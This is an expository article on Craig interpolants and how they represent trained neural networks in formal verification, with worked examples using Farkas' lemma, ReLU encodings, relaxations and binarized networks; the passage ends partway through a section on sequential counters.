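# Symbolic interpolants as constraint representations of neural networks in verification

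## What a symbolic interpolant is

A symbolic interpolant, or Craig interpolant, is a formula that separates two contradictory sets of constraints and contains only the variables that both sets share. The logician William Craig proved in the 1950s that such formulas exist. Engineers have used them since 2003 to prove that circuits and programs are free of particular errors, and a few researchers have applied them to trained neural networks since about 2017. An interpolant can stand in for part of a network by briefly describing the values a layer can produce or the inputs that lead to a given output.

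For verification, a neural network is a function from one list of numbers to another, computed in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds constants, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. The most common is the ReLU, max(0, x), which is either inactive (output 0) or active (output x). A layer's outputs are called its activations. Training sets the weights from examples, so there is no hand-written design to consult to predict what the network will do on an untested input.

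### The verification question

Verifying a neural network can mean determining whether any input in a set W leads to an output in a forbidden set S. For example, W might contain every photograph that differs from a particular photograph by a few grey levels per pixel, and S every output that ranks the wrong label first. If no input in W leads to an output in S, the network is locally robust around that photograph. Testing can find an input that leads to S, but it can practically never show that none exists, because W contains far too many inputs to try.

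The image of W is the set of outputs that the function produces from inputs in W. For a network consisting of a single ReLU, y = max(0, x), the image of the interval from −1 to 2 is the interval from 0 to 2. The preimage of S is the set of all inputs that the function maps into S, so for the same ReLU the preimage of "y is at least 1" is "x is at least 1". *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation* (Dathathri, Gao and Murray, 2019) gives a more practical example, a controller that balances a pole on a cart by pushing left or right. The preimage of "right" is the set of all observations on which the controller pushes right. No input in W can produce a forbidden output if the image of W does not overlap S or, equivalently, if W does not overlap the preimage of S.

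Dathathri and colleagues point out that an exact preimage can have exponentially many linear pieces in the worst case. Verifiers therefore use approximations that err in a known direction. An overapproximation provably contains the exact set, as the interval from 0 to 2.5 contains the image above. An underapproximation provably lies inside the exact set, as the interval from 0.5 to 1.5 does.

Suppose the forbidden outputs are those with y at least 3. The overapproximation from 0 to 2.5 contains none of them, so the true image contains none either, and the property is proved. A looser overapproximation from 0 to 4 is inconclusive, because the forbidden outputs it contains may all lie outside the true image. The same reasoning works backwards. If O overapproximates the preimage of the forbidden set and does not intersect W, the network is safe on W. If the property instead requires every output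 to fall in an allowed set, it is enough to underapproximate the preimage of that set and check that the result contains W.

Forward methods, which push ranges of values from the input to the output, certify local robustness much faster than solver-based methods. Dathathri and colleagues concede that direct verification beats their own approach for a few simple properties of this sort. They object that output ranges don't directly answer questions such as what makes the cart go left, and the answer to that question is a description of inputs.

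A computer can reason about all these sets once someone writes them as formulas. A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values for its variables makes it true. For example, "x ≥ 1 and x + y ≤ 3" is satisfiable (take x = 1 and y = 0), while "x ≥ 1 and x ≤ 0" is unsatisfiable. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that decides whether a formula containing arithmetic is satisfiable. A ReLU with input x and output y can be written as "(x ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (x ≥ 0 and y = x)". If we add the constraints x ≤ 2 and y ≥ 3, the solver reports "unsatisfiable", which proves that no input up to 2 produces an output of 3 or more. Formulas of this kind combine linear inequalities over the real numbers using "and", "or" and "not", with no "for all" or "there exists". They make up quantifier-free linear real arithmetic (QF_LRA), which can express a whole ReLU network.

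The bare verdict "unsatisfiable" explains very little. An interpolant condenses the reason for it into a formula that people and programs can use again.

A symbolic interpolant is a formula that is implied by one formula and implies another. It involves no estimate, and it holds for every point of the sets concerned. The name can cause confusion with numerical interpolation, which estimates unknown values between known data points, for instance by drawing a smooth curve through five temperature readings and reading off a sixth. A numerical interpolant is a function that may be wrong between the data points.

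### Craig's theorem

The theorem comes from two 1957 papers, Craig's *Linear reasoning. A new form of the Herbrand-Gentzen theorem* and its companion *Three uses of the Herbrand-Gentzen theorem*. In the companion paper, Craig wanted to show that if a functional relationship holds between concepts that a system of first-order logic can express, then the system can also express and prove that relationship.

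*Interpolation in First-Order Logic* (ten Cate and Comer, 2025) states the result for implications and illustrates it with an example. The first formula is "there is a cat, and every cat is big and green", and it implies the second, "something big is a cat or a dog". Both contain "cat" and "big", but "green" occurs only in the first and "dog" only in the second. An interpolant is a formula in the common vocabulary that follows from the first formula and implies the second. "There is a big cat" and "there is a cat, and every cat is big" are both interpolants here, so one implication can have several.

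Verification uses the same theorem turned round. A formula implies another exactly when it contradicts the other's negation, so one can start from a contradiction instead. If A and B are formulas that cannot both hold, there is a formula I such that

1. A implies I;
2. I and B contradict each other;
3. every variable in I occurs in both A and B.

Koopmann, Wernhard and Wolter (2025), in *Interpolation in Classical Propositional Logic*, call such a formula a Craig separator to distinguish it from the implication version, and note that people in verification often just say "Craig interpolant". The two versions are interchangeable in classical logic, and the neural-network papers follow the usage in verification.

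The first condition makes I an overapproximation of A, because every point that satisfies A also satisfies I. The second makes the complement of I an overapproximation of B. Since I and B have no common solution, every point that satisfies B satisfies "not I", so the interpolant separates A from B.

Without the third condition the theorem would be trivial, since A itself implies A and contradicts B. Craig showed that an interpolant never needs symbols that appear in only one of the two formulas, and this is the useful part for a network. Let A describe the inputs in W and the first few layers, and let B describe the remaining layers and a forbidden output. A and B then share only the activations at the cut between the layers, so I describes a set of these activations. This set contains everything the first layers can produce from W, so it overapproximates the image of W. Its complement contains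 every activation from which the remaining layers reach a forbidden output, so it overapproximates the preimage of the forbidden outputs.

Craig's original theorem concerns pure logic, in which + and ≤ have no fixed meaning. The main survey for verifiers, Rümmer's *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2025), gives the version for formulas with arithmetic or other data types built in. Symbols such as + and ≤ may then appear in any interpolant. An interpolant still always exists, but it may need a quantifier ("there exists"), which makes it much harder for a solver to use. Rümmer gives an example with arrays (numbered lists of values). Let A state that one array results from another by a single write, and let B state that the two arrays differ at two different positions. These contradict each other, but in the standard theory of arrays every interpolant needs a quantifier to express,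 in some form, that there exists a position and a value for the write. In linear real arithmetic, any two contradictory quantifier-free formulas have a quantifier-free interpolant, which is sufficient for ReLU networks.

Interpolation is harder for integer constraints. Rümmer gives a family of contradictory pairs of such constraints for which the interpolant grows exponentially with the length of the constraints if it is written using only inequalities and divisibility statements.

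### Farkas' lemma, and an interpolant worked out by hand

For conjunctions of linear inequalities there is a recipe for interpolants that fits on a few lines. It rests on Farkas' lemma, a classical result from linear programming. Write each inequality as 0 ≤ t, where t is a sum of variables with coefficients plus a constant. The lemma implies that a list of such inequalities 0 ≤ t1, …, 0 ≤ tn has no solution over the real numbers exactly when there are weights λ1, …, λn, none of them negative, for which

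λ1·t1 + … + λn·tn

simplifies to a negative constant. One direction is obvious: at a point that satisfied all the inequalities the weighted sum could not be negative. The lemma's substance is the other direction, that whenever the inequalities conflict, some choice of weights exposes the conflict as an absurdity like 0 ≤ −2.

Suppose a layer has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two activations, h1 and h2, with the ReLUs left out for now. Let A consist of h1 = x1 + x2 − 1, h2 = x1 − x2 and the input bound x1 ≤ 1. Let B be the condition h1 + h2 ≥ 1.5, under which the rest of the network would produce a forbidden output. Each equation is equivalent to two inequalities, one in each direction, and the proof needs only one of them.

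| Inequality | Comes from | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ x1 + x2 − 1 − h1 | A, first equation | 1 |
| 0 ≤ x1 − x2 − h2 | A, second equation | 1 |
| 0 ≤ 1 − x1 | A, input bound | 2 |
| 0 ≤ h1 + h2 − 1.5 | B | 1 |

Add up the three rows of A first. The first two give 2·x1 − 1 − h1 − h2, in which x2 has already cancelled. Twice the bound contributes 2 − 2·x1, which removes x1 and leaves 0 ≤ 1 − h1 − h2, that is,

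h1 + h2 ≤ 1.

Adding the row of B gives 0 ≤ −0.5, so A and B contradict each other. The interpolant is the A-side sum alone.

All three conditions hold, for reasons that apply to every example. A implies h1 + h2 ≤ 1, because adding true inequalities with non-negative weights produces a true inequality. This inequality contradicts B, because together they yield 0 ≤ −0.5. Every variable must cancel in the full sum, because the result contains only constants. Since B contains neither x1 nor x2, they must cancel within the A-side sum. Rümmer proves the general statement in the same way.

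The recipe also leaves out constraints in A that the contradiction does not need. Suppose A also contained the bounds 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1. Since h1 − h2 equals 2·x2 − 1, the activations would also satisfy −1 ≤ h1 − h2 ≤ 1, and the exact image would be a strip instead of a half-space (the set of points that satisfy one linear inequality). The refutation in the table would remain valid with weight 0 for the new bounds and would still yield h1 + h2 ≤ 1, which is coarser than the exact image but shorter to write down.

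Farkas' lemma covers conjunctions of non-strict inequalities, and Motzkin's transposition theorem also covers strict ones such as h < 2. The "or" in every ReLU requires a split into cases, and Rümmer gives rules for combining the results. Let A be h = max(0, x) and x ≤ 1, and let B be h ≥ 2. In the inactive case h = 0, and Farkas' lemma gives h ≤ 0; in the active case h = x, and it gives h ≤ 1. Because the split came from A, the interpolant must allow for both cases, so the results are joined with "or". This gives "h ≤ 0 or h ≤ 1", which simplifies to h ≤ 1. If the split had come from B, the results would be joined with "and", because each partial interpolant would rule out only one case of B. The number of possible cases doubles with each ReLU. Solvers avoid visiting most of them when they can, but an interpolant taken from a long proof may still be large and complicated.

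### Stronger and weaker interpolants

The negation of B is another interpolant in the worked example, and finding it takes no effort. B is h1 + h2 ≥ 1.5, so its negation is h1 + h2 < 1.5. A implies this inequality, which contradicts B and uses only the shared variables h1 and h2.

One formula is stronger than another if the first implies the second, which is the usual definition, given in *Interpolation Properties and SAT-based Model Checking* (2012). So h1 + h2 ≤ 1 is strictly stronger than h1 + h2 < 1.5, because the point h1 = 1.2, h2 = 0 satisfies only the second. There are infinitely many interpolants between them, since h1 + h2 ≤ c is an interpolant for any number c from 1 up to but not including 1.5. The boundaries don't have to be straight either, as "h1 + h2 ≤ 1, or else h1 ≤ 0 and h1 + h2 ≤ 1.4" also satisfies all three conditions. Joining two interpolants for the same pair with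 "and" or "or" always gives another interpolant. Koopmann and colleagues prove this for propositional logic (formulas whose variables are only true or false), and it holds here for the same reason.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, restate a folklore result that every interpolant of propositional formulas A and B lies between a strongest and a weakest one. The strongest is A with its private variables projected away. It holds for given shared values when some values of the private variables complete them to a solution of A. The weakest is the negation of the formula left after projecting away B's private variables. Linear real arithmetic permits the same projections, so the result holds there too. In the example, one can choose x2 freely and x1 as far below 1 as one likes, so every pair of activations with h1 + h2 ≤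 1 occurs. The A-side sum is therefore both the exact image and the strongest interpolant, and the negation of B is the weakest.

The Farkas recipe happened to give the strongest interpolant in the hand-derived example, but it does not always do so. If A is "h1 ≤ 0 and h2 ≤ 0" and B is "h1 + h2 ≥ 1", the recipe adds A's two inequalities to get h1 + h2 ≤ 0, which loses the fact that each activation is at most 0. Keeping the two inequalities separate gives a stronger interpolant. *Efficient Generation of Craig Interpolants in Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (2009) develops this observation into a technique. Later variants of the Farkas recipe let the user choose the interpolant's strength. For example, USI's *LRA Interpolation* documents a setting in the solver OpenSMT that ranges from the A-side sum towards weaker interpolants.

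The best strength for an interpolant depends on its use. A strong interpolant tightly describes what the first layers produce. The negation of a weak one tightly describes the dangerous activations, and a weak interpolant also stays valid under more changes to A. If the input bound in the example were relaxed to x1 ≤ 1.2, h1 + h2 could reach 1.4, which would violate h1 + h2 ≤ 1 but not h1 + h2 < 1.5. The strongest and weakest interpolants are exact, but they bring back the size problem that led people to approximate, so any shorter interpolant has to lie between them.

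### Why program verifiers adopted interpolants

Rümmer writes that interpolation came into verification with the discovery that it can help find invariants. An invariant of a program loop is a condition that holds when the loop starts, that each pass through the loop preserves, and that guarantees the desired result at the end. The hard part is finding an invariant, which then reduces a proof about any number of passes to three finite checks.

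Rümmer's example is a program that computes Fibonacci numbers. It starts with a = 0 and b = 1, and each pass replaces a by b and b by a + b. The goal is to prove that a never ends up negative. The condition a ≥ 0 is true throughout every run, but it fails as an invariant because it also allows a = 0 and b = −1, which one pass turns into a state where a is −1. The program never reaches a = 0 and b = −1, but the invariant has to exclude it. The condition "a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0" does, and it works as an invariant.

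To find such a condition automatically, a verifier can unroll the loop into two passes and cut the resulting straight-line program in the middle. Let A describe everything before the cut, and let B describe everything after it together with the condition that the result is negative. If the program is correct for two passes, A and B contradict each other. They share only the values of the program's variables at the cut, and an invariant is stated over those same variables. Rümmer lists two interpolants for this pair. The first, "a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0", is the invariant. The second, b ≥ 1, holds at the cut but is not an invariant, since a = −5 and b = 1 satisfy it and the next b is −4. The verifier therefore still has to check each interpolant, and if one is unhelpful, it must try again with more passes or a different cut.

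Such candidates are good often enough to have changed the field. In 2003, Kenneth McMillan proposed using interpolants to overapproximate the states a system can reach, repeating the step until the set stops growing. The method began with hardware circuits and propositional logic, and others extended it to software. Rümmer attributes much of its success to solvers extracting interpolants from proofs. A proof tends to use only the facts that matter for the contradiction, so the interpolant leaves out the rest of the program, just as the hand-derived one left out the bounds on x2.

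Dathathri and colleagues appeal to the same practice when they propose to analyse a large network piece by piece, as software engineers do with programs. A layer then corresponds to a program statement, and its activations correspond to the program's variables at that point. A feedforward network has no loop, so verifying it requires no loop invariant, and the goal is to find the intermediate condition at the cut. A loop does arise when the network controls a machine, because each output then helps determine the next input.

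## Writing a trained network as constraints and dividing them in two

A solver can produce an interpolant only after someone has written the network as a formula and split it into A and B. Writing the formula is mechanical, but choosing the split takes more thought because it determines whether the interpolant describes activations or inputs, and whether it overapproximates or underapproximates the exact set.

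### Layers, classes and properties as linear constraints

After training, the weights are fixed numbers. A neuron with weights 2 and −3 and added constant 0.5 computes z = 2·x1 − 3·x2 + 0.5, which is a linear equation in x1, x2 and z. If the weights were also unknowns, as they are during training, the formula would contain products of variables and would not be linear. Convolutional layers, which image networks use to look for the same small pattern all over a picture, can be written the same way. Ehlers (2017) points out in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* that they are just linear neurons that share weights.

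For a ReLU with input x and output y, the formula given earlier, "(x ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (x ≥ 0 and y = x)", works unchanged. Both halves cover x = 0, and both give y = 0 there. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, prefers a pair of implications, "if x > 0 then y = x" and "if x ≤ 0 then y = 0". Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, use the if-then-else operator built into SMT solvers. All three versions have the same solutions. A max-pooling neuron, whose output y is the largest of its inputs x1, …, xk, needs the inequalities y ≥ x1, …, y ≥ xk together with "y = x1 or … or y = xk".

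The formula for the whole network joins all these constraints with "and", and its length grows only in proportion to the number of neurons and connections. Albarghouthi shows that the formula's solutions are exactly the runs of the network, provided the network computes with real numbers. Actual computers round, and Albarghouthi cites work by Jia and Rinard showing that a network verified over the reals may not be robust once rounding is included. Solvers have a logic for rounded arithmetic, but Kolárik and colleagues consider sound solving and interpolation much harder in it, and they use the reals.

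A classifier has one output per class and predicts the class with the largest output, an operation called argmax. "The network predicts class c" therefore means that yc > yj for every other class j, which is a set of inequalities joined by "and". The negation joins the opposite inequalities, yj ≥ yc, by "or". For a digit recogniser, "not a 3" means that at least one of nine inequalities holds. Kolárik and colleagues instead require some other output to be strictly greater than yc, so a tie does not count as a change of class in their formula.

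Many classifiers end with a softmax, which turns the outputs into probabilities by replacing yi with exp(yi) / (exp(y1) + … + exp(yk)). Linear arithmetic has no exponentials, so Dathathri and colleagues leave the softmax out. This doesn't change which class has the largest probability, because exp is an increasing function and the divisor is the same positive number for every class. Leaving it out works only if the property concerns which class has the largest probability. With two classes, "the network gives class 1 a probability of at least 0.9" still has a linear form, y1 − y2 ≥ ln 9. With three classes it becomes exp(y2 − y1) + exp(y3 − y1) ≤ 1/9, which defines a set with a curved boundary.

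The property must also be written as constraints. Albarghouthi puts every property in the form "if the precondition holds and the network runs, then the postcondition holds". To prove it, one runs a solver on the precondition, the network and the *negated* postcondition together. Suppose a network that tells cats from dogs correctly labels a photograph as a cat, and the property is that changing each pixel's brightness by up to 0.1 never alters the label. The precondition is |xi − ci| ≤ 0.1 for every pixel i, where ci is its original brightness. Each of these constraints can be written as the two linear inequalities xi − ci ≤ 0.1 and ci − xi ≤ 0.1. The negated postcondition is that the dog output is at least as large as the cat output. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the property holds. If it finds a solution, the values of the xi are an altered photograph that the network does not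 clearly label as a cat.

### Two to the power n, and Ehlers' relaxation

The difficulty lies in the word "or". Once somebody has chosen a phase, active or inactive, for every ReLU, only a list of linear inequalities remains, and linear programming can decide that quickly. But n ReLUs allow up to 2^n choices, which for 50 of them is already about 10^15. A max-pooling neuron with k inputs multiplies the number by k. Ehlers' simplified digit recogniser, a small network by any standard, has 48 max-pooling neurons with 16 inputs each and 18 ReLUs. That makes 16^48 · 2^18 = 2^210 combinations. (The paper prints 2^162, which doesn't match its own factors.)

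Bounds usually rule out most of these combinations, so they don't have to be examined. The inputs normally have known ranges, such as 0 to 1 for a pixel, and propagating them through the layers gives a lower bound l and an upper bound u for the weighted sum that enters each ReLU. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always active, and if u ≤ 0, it is always inactive. In both cases, a single equation replaces the "or".

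If l < 0 < u, both phases remain possible. Ehlers then encloses the ReLU in a triangle. With c for the weighted sum and d for the output, the constraints are

d ≥ 0, d ≥ c, d ≤ u·(c − l)/(u − l).

The first two constraints keep the output on or above the flat and slanted parts of the ReLU. The third keeps it on or below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together they describe the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u, and they contain no "or". With bounds −1 and 1, the third constraint is d ≤ (c + 1)/2, so at c = 0 the relaxed neuron may output anything from 0 to 0.5, whereas the real one outputs 0.

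Ehlers gives a similar relaxation for max-pooling, which needs only the lower bounds li of the inputs ci. The output d must be at least as large as every input, and at most the sum of the inputs minus the sum of every li except the largest. For two inputs whose lower bounds are 0, d can take any value from the larger input to c1 + c2.

If the relaxation replaces the exact encoding, the constraints overapproximate the network's behaviour. A proof that they have no solution still holds for the real network, but a solution is no longer a reliable counterexample, because it may be a run that the real network cannot produce. If the relaxed A contradicts B, their interpolant is also an interpolant for the exact A and B, and when B is also a plain list of inequalities, the Farkas recipe gives this interpolant as a single half-space. If the relaxed A is compatible with B, the two have no interpolant,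 even though the exact A may well contradict B.

The two encodings can also be combined. The relaxation follows from the exact encoding and the bounds, so adding it removes no solutions and may save the solver a great deal of search. Ehlers tested this on 500 problems about a network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. The SMT solver Yices and the optimiser Gurobi were both too slow for practical use on the exact encoding alone. With the relaxation added, Gurobi became slightly faster in most cases than Ehlers' own solver, Planet, while Yices improved but remained slower than Planet. The gain shrinks quickly as the allowed changes to the input grow. On the digit recogniser, Planet took less than two minutes to prove that changes of up to 8% to the inner pixels could not turn a particular 3 into a 4, but at 12% it had no answer after four hours.

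Kolárik and colleagues remove the "or" differently. They fix selected neurons in the phase each has at one sample input and add the conditions for these phases to the final result. The result then holds for the original network, but only where the selected neurons are in these phases.

### A network with two ReLUs

The following network is constructed for illustration. It is the layer from the earlier Farkas example with its ReLUs put back. The inputs x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, the activations are

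h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) and h2 = max(0, x1 − x2),

and an output is forbidden if h1 + h2 ≥ 1.5.

Bounding each neuron separately gives a range of −1 to 1 for both weighted sums and 0 to 1 for both activations. The sum of the activations could then be as large as 2, which is too loose a bound to prove anything useful. Separate bounds ignore that both neurons depend on x2. The activations can't both be 1, because h1 = 1 requires x2 = 1 and h2 = 1 requires x2 = 0.

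The exact encoding has four cases. All four occur because the lines x1 + x2 = 1 and x1 = x2 cut the input square into four triangles.

| h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 equals | Input bounds needed | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | 0 | none | 0 |
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 − 1 | x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1 | 1 |
| inactive | active | x1 − x2 | x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≥ 0 | 1 |
| active | active | 2·x1 − 1 | x1 ≤ 1, used twice | 1 |

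Let A be the input bounds and the two ReLUs, and let B be h1 + h2 ≥ 1.5. Applied to each case, Farkas' lemma gives h1 + h2 ≤ 0 once and h1 + h2 ≤ 1 three times. Joined with "or", these reduce to the weakest of them. The single inequality

h1 + h2 ≤ 1

is therefore an interpolant, and it proves that the network never produces a forbidden output. The exact image is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The interpolant keeps the slanted side of this triangle and drops the other two, which play no part in the contradiction. The separate bounds do the opposite and keep the two sides that don't matter here.

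Ehlers' relaxation falls between these results. With the bounds −1 and 1, it gives h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 and h2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. Adding the two yields h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 0.5, which can be as large as 1.5. This bound is tighter than 2, but it just touches the forbidden set, so the relaxation alone fails to prove the property. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, it permits h1 = h2 = 0.75, whereas the network produces h1 = h2 = 0.5. The relaxation still reduces the number of cases to three, because if h1 is inactive, the relaxed h2 is at most 1 and the case is closed without checking the phase of h2.

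Ehlers' solver can also add the forbidden condition to the relaxed constraints and recompute the bounds. In this example, doing so rules out the condition without splitting into cases. The condition h1 + h2 ≥ 1.5 forces x1 = 1, so both weighted sums lie between 0 and 1 and both ReLUs must be active. Then h1 + h2 = x2 + (1 − x2) = 1, which is a contradiction. For interpolation, only bounds derived from A alone may be added to A. The equation x1 = 1 follows from A and B together, but not from A alone. Adding it to A could produce the interpolant h1 + h2 = 1, which excludes the activations (0, 0) even though the network can produce them.

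### Three ways to divide the constraints

Researchers have divided network constraints in three main ways, and the resulting interpolants mean different things.

| A | B | Shared variables | The interpolant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input set and early layers | Later layers and forbidden output | Activations at the cut | overapproximates the reachable activations |
| One layer and a target set for its outputs | Sampled points that miss the target | Inputs to that layer | overapproximates the preimage of the target |
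| An input point or region | Network, input ranges and "not class c" | Inputs to the network | underapproximates the region of class c |

The two-ReLU example used the division in the first row. That is the only row where we don't know in advance whether A and B contradict each other. If they don't, the solver returns an input that leads to a forbidden output, and there is no interpolant. A proof about a binarized image classifier, whose activations take only two values, uses the same division, but with true-or-false variables instead of real-valued ones.

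A network with many layers can be cut in many places, and Kolárik and colleagues tried a version that covers all the cuts at once. They treat each move from one layer to the next as a step of a system whose state is the current list of activations, and look for an invariant like those used for program loops. The invariant is a condition on the layer number and the activations that holds for the chosen input and guarantees class c at the last layer. At any given layer, the activations produced from the chosen input satisfy this condition, and any activations from which the later layers reach another class violate it, so the condition restricted to that layer is an interpolant for the cut there. Their solver finds the invariant by filling in templates such as "in layer 3, this neuron is at most …" and checking the results, rather than by extracting it from a proof.

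Dathathri and colleagues divide the constraints as in the second row. A requires that the layer map a vector p into the target set. B requires that p be one of finitely many points, each computed by running the network on a sampled input whose final output lies outside the set of interest. The procedure selects the samples so that they miss the target, so no solver has to find the contradiction.

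Suppose we want to know which inputs of the two-ReLU network give h1 ≥ 0.5. The exact preimage is x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5. If the samples are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), then x1 + x2 ≥ 1.2 is an interpolant. It is guaranteed to contain the whole preimage, but it also contains (0.7, 0.6), where h1 is 0.3, because no sample lies there. The samples keep the interpolant from becoming too large to be useful. Without them, B would be empty, and the formula "true", which holds everywhere, would be an interpolant.

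In the third row, A can be a single input. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) starts from a sample that the network assigns to class c. A fixes every input variable to its value in the sample. B contains the network, the permitted range of every input variable, and the condition that the class is not c. A and B again contradict each other by construction, and the contradiction is comparatively easy to check because all the input variables are fixed. The interpolant contains the sample and has no point in common with B, so the network assigns class c to every permitted input that satisfies it. The same method can also enlarge a region already known to belong to c.

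In the two-ReLU network, for example, we can label an input "high" if h1 + h2 ≥ 0.5 and "low" otherwise. The input (0.2, 0.4) is low, since both activations are 0. One interpolant is x1 < 0.5. Every permitted input in this region is low, because h1 + h2 is at most x1 when only one ReLU is active, and both can be active only if x1 ≥ 0.5. The region misses some low inputs, such as (0.6, 0.5), where the sum is 0.2. It also includes high inputs outside the permitted range, which an interpolant can do because the range constraints belong to B. For instance, x1 = 0.2 and x2 = 5 satisfy x1 < 0.5, but h1 is 4.2.

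By definition, an interpolant contains all of A and none of B, so the direction of its error depends on which of them is the complicated set of interest. If that set is A, the interpolant contains it and errs by being too large. In the third row that set is B, and the interpolant lies outside it.

### Smooth activations and neural interpolants

Everything so far relies on activations made of straight pieces. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and the similar function tanh are S-shaped curves, which linear arithmetic cannot describe exactly. Albarghouthi instead encloses the curve in a series of boxes. Because the sigmoid always increases, an input between 0 and 1 must give an output between 0.5 and about 0.73. These two ranges form one box, and similar boxes cover all other inputs. Using more and narrower boxes improves the approximation, but every box adds another case. As with Ehlers' triangle,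 proofs still hold for the actual network, but counterexamples may not.

Exact reasoning about such networks leads to unsolved problems in mathematics. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and Barrett, 2023) considers a class of networks that includes those with sigmoid and tanh. It shows that an algorithm can always decide verification questions for this class if and only if a well-known open problem of Tarski has a positive answer. The problem is whether any algorithm can decide all statements about the real numbers that involve the exponential function. *Verisig* (2018) shows that reachability for sigmoid networks is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true. It also offers a practical alternative called δ-decidability, in which loosening every constraint by a small number δ makes the question decidable.

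Interpolation for curved constraints has made the most progress on polynomials. The idea resembles the Farkas recipe. Let A consist of the inequalities p1 ≥ 0, …, pm ≥ 0, where the pi are polynomials, and form

h = σ0 + σ1·p1 + … + σm·pm.

The weights σi are now sums of squares of polynomials instead of non-negative numbers. These sums can't be negative either, so h ≥ 0 wherever A holds. If the same method shows that −h is positive throughout B, then h separates A from B. Semidefinite programming, an optimisation technique, can search for the weights.

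If the variables are bounded, a polynomial separator exists for any two disjoint sets described by finitely many non-strict polynomial inequalities, but if they are unbounded, there may not be one. In *Nonlinear Craig Interpolant Generation over Unbounded Domains by Separating Semialgebraic Sets*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove that under certain conditions, an expression of the form h1 + h2·√(1 + ‖x‖²), where h1 and h2 are polynomials, separates the sets even when the variables are unbounded. This result matters less for networks than for other systems because network inputs usually have known ranges.

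The sigmoid, however, is not a polynomial. According to Wu and colleagues, the general approach to such functions is to replace them with polynomial or linear ones. They also describe a method by Gao and Zufferey that extracts interpolants from the proofs of a δ-decision solver, which accepts exponentials and differential equations as long as every variable is bounded. A third option is to learn the interpolant from examples, as *NIL* does for formulas that may contain functions like exp. *NIL* treats interpolation as a classification problem. It looks for a polynomial that separates sample points of A from sample points of B, checks the candidate against the full formulas, adds any counterexample to the samples, and tries again.

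Lin, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Synthesis of Neural Craig Interpolant via Counterexample Guided Deep Learning*, replace the polynomial in this loop with a neural network. The resulting "neural interpolant" is the condition N(x) > 0, where N is a network trained to be positive on A and negative on B. The name can be confusing, because the network is the separating formula, while A and B may describe a program or a physical system with no network in it. The same loop has become common in control engineering. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes training networks as certificates that a system is stable or safe. The training penalises violations of the certificate's conditions at sampled points, and an SMT solver then checks those conditions everywhere.

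A ReLU network that passes the check would satisfy all three conditions in the definition of an interpolant, since N(x) > 0 is a formula of linear real arithmetic. It can also represent shapes that would otherwise need a very long list of half-spaces. But it is much less useful for understanding a network, because readers can't see its meaning from the formula as they can with h1 + h2 ≤ 1. Any solver that uses it in a further proof also has to split its ReLUs into cases again. Wu and colleagues further object that the learning methods, including neural ones, are guaranteed to finish with an answer only if they resort to quantifier elimination, an exact procedure whose running time grows doubly exponentially.

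## Checking a binarized image classifier in two halves

In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2018, preprint 2017), Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues split a trained image classifier in two and searched for misclassified inputs by passing information between the halves. The classifier is a binarized neural network, meaning that every weight and activation is either −1 or 1. Engineers build such networks because they use little memory and run fast on small devices. They also suit verification, because each activation has two possible values and can be represented by a true-or-false variable. A SAT solver, which decides formulas whose variables are all true or false, can therefore replace an SMT solver. Rounding is also less of a concern, because computers add −1s and 1s exactly.

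### From a neuron to a counter

A neuron in this network multiplies each input xj by a weight aj, adds up the results and adds a constant b, which gives y. A step known as batch normalization then rescales y to

z = α·(y − μ)/σ + γ,

where μ and σ are the mean and spread of y during training, and α and γ are learned numbers. The neuron outputs 1 if z ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise.

Only the sign of z matters, so the formula doesn't need y or z as variables. If α is positive, z ≥ 0 is equivalent to

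a1·x1 + … + an·xn ≥ μ − b − σγ/α.

The left side is always an integer, so rounding the right side up to an integer C doesn't change when the inequality holds. If α is negative, the inequality reverses and the right side is rounded down instead.

The weighted sum depends only on how many inputs have the same sign as their weights. Each of these inputs contributes 1, and every other input contributes −1. If there are k of them among the n inputs, the sum is k − (n − k) = 2k − n. The neuron therefore outputs 1 exactly when k is at least D, where D is (n + C)/2 rounded up. A condition of the form "at least D of these n statements are true" is called a cardinality constraint.

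Narodytska and colleagues give the example of a neuron with two inputs, weights 1 and −1, b = −0.5, α = 0.12, μ = −0.1, σ = 2 and γ = 0.1. The right side of the inequality is −0.1 + 0.5 − 2·0.1/0.12, or about −1.27, which rounds up to C = −1. With n = 2 this gives D = 1, so one agreeing input is enough.

| x1 | x2 | Inputs that agree with their weights | z | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.076 | 1 |
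| 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.196 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.044 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.076 | 1 |

Five real-valued parameters have collapsed into "x1 is 1 or x2 is −1", and the two descriptions agree on every input.

Most SAT solvers accept only clauses, which join variables and negated variables with "or", so larger counts need one more translation. A sequential counter introduces a variable r(i, j) for "at least j of the first i statements are true". If li is the i-th statement, then

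r(i, j) holds exactly when r(i−1, j) holds, or li and r(i−1, j−1) both hold.

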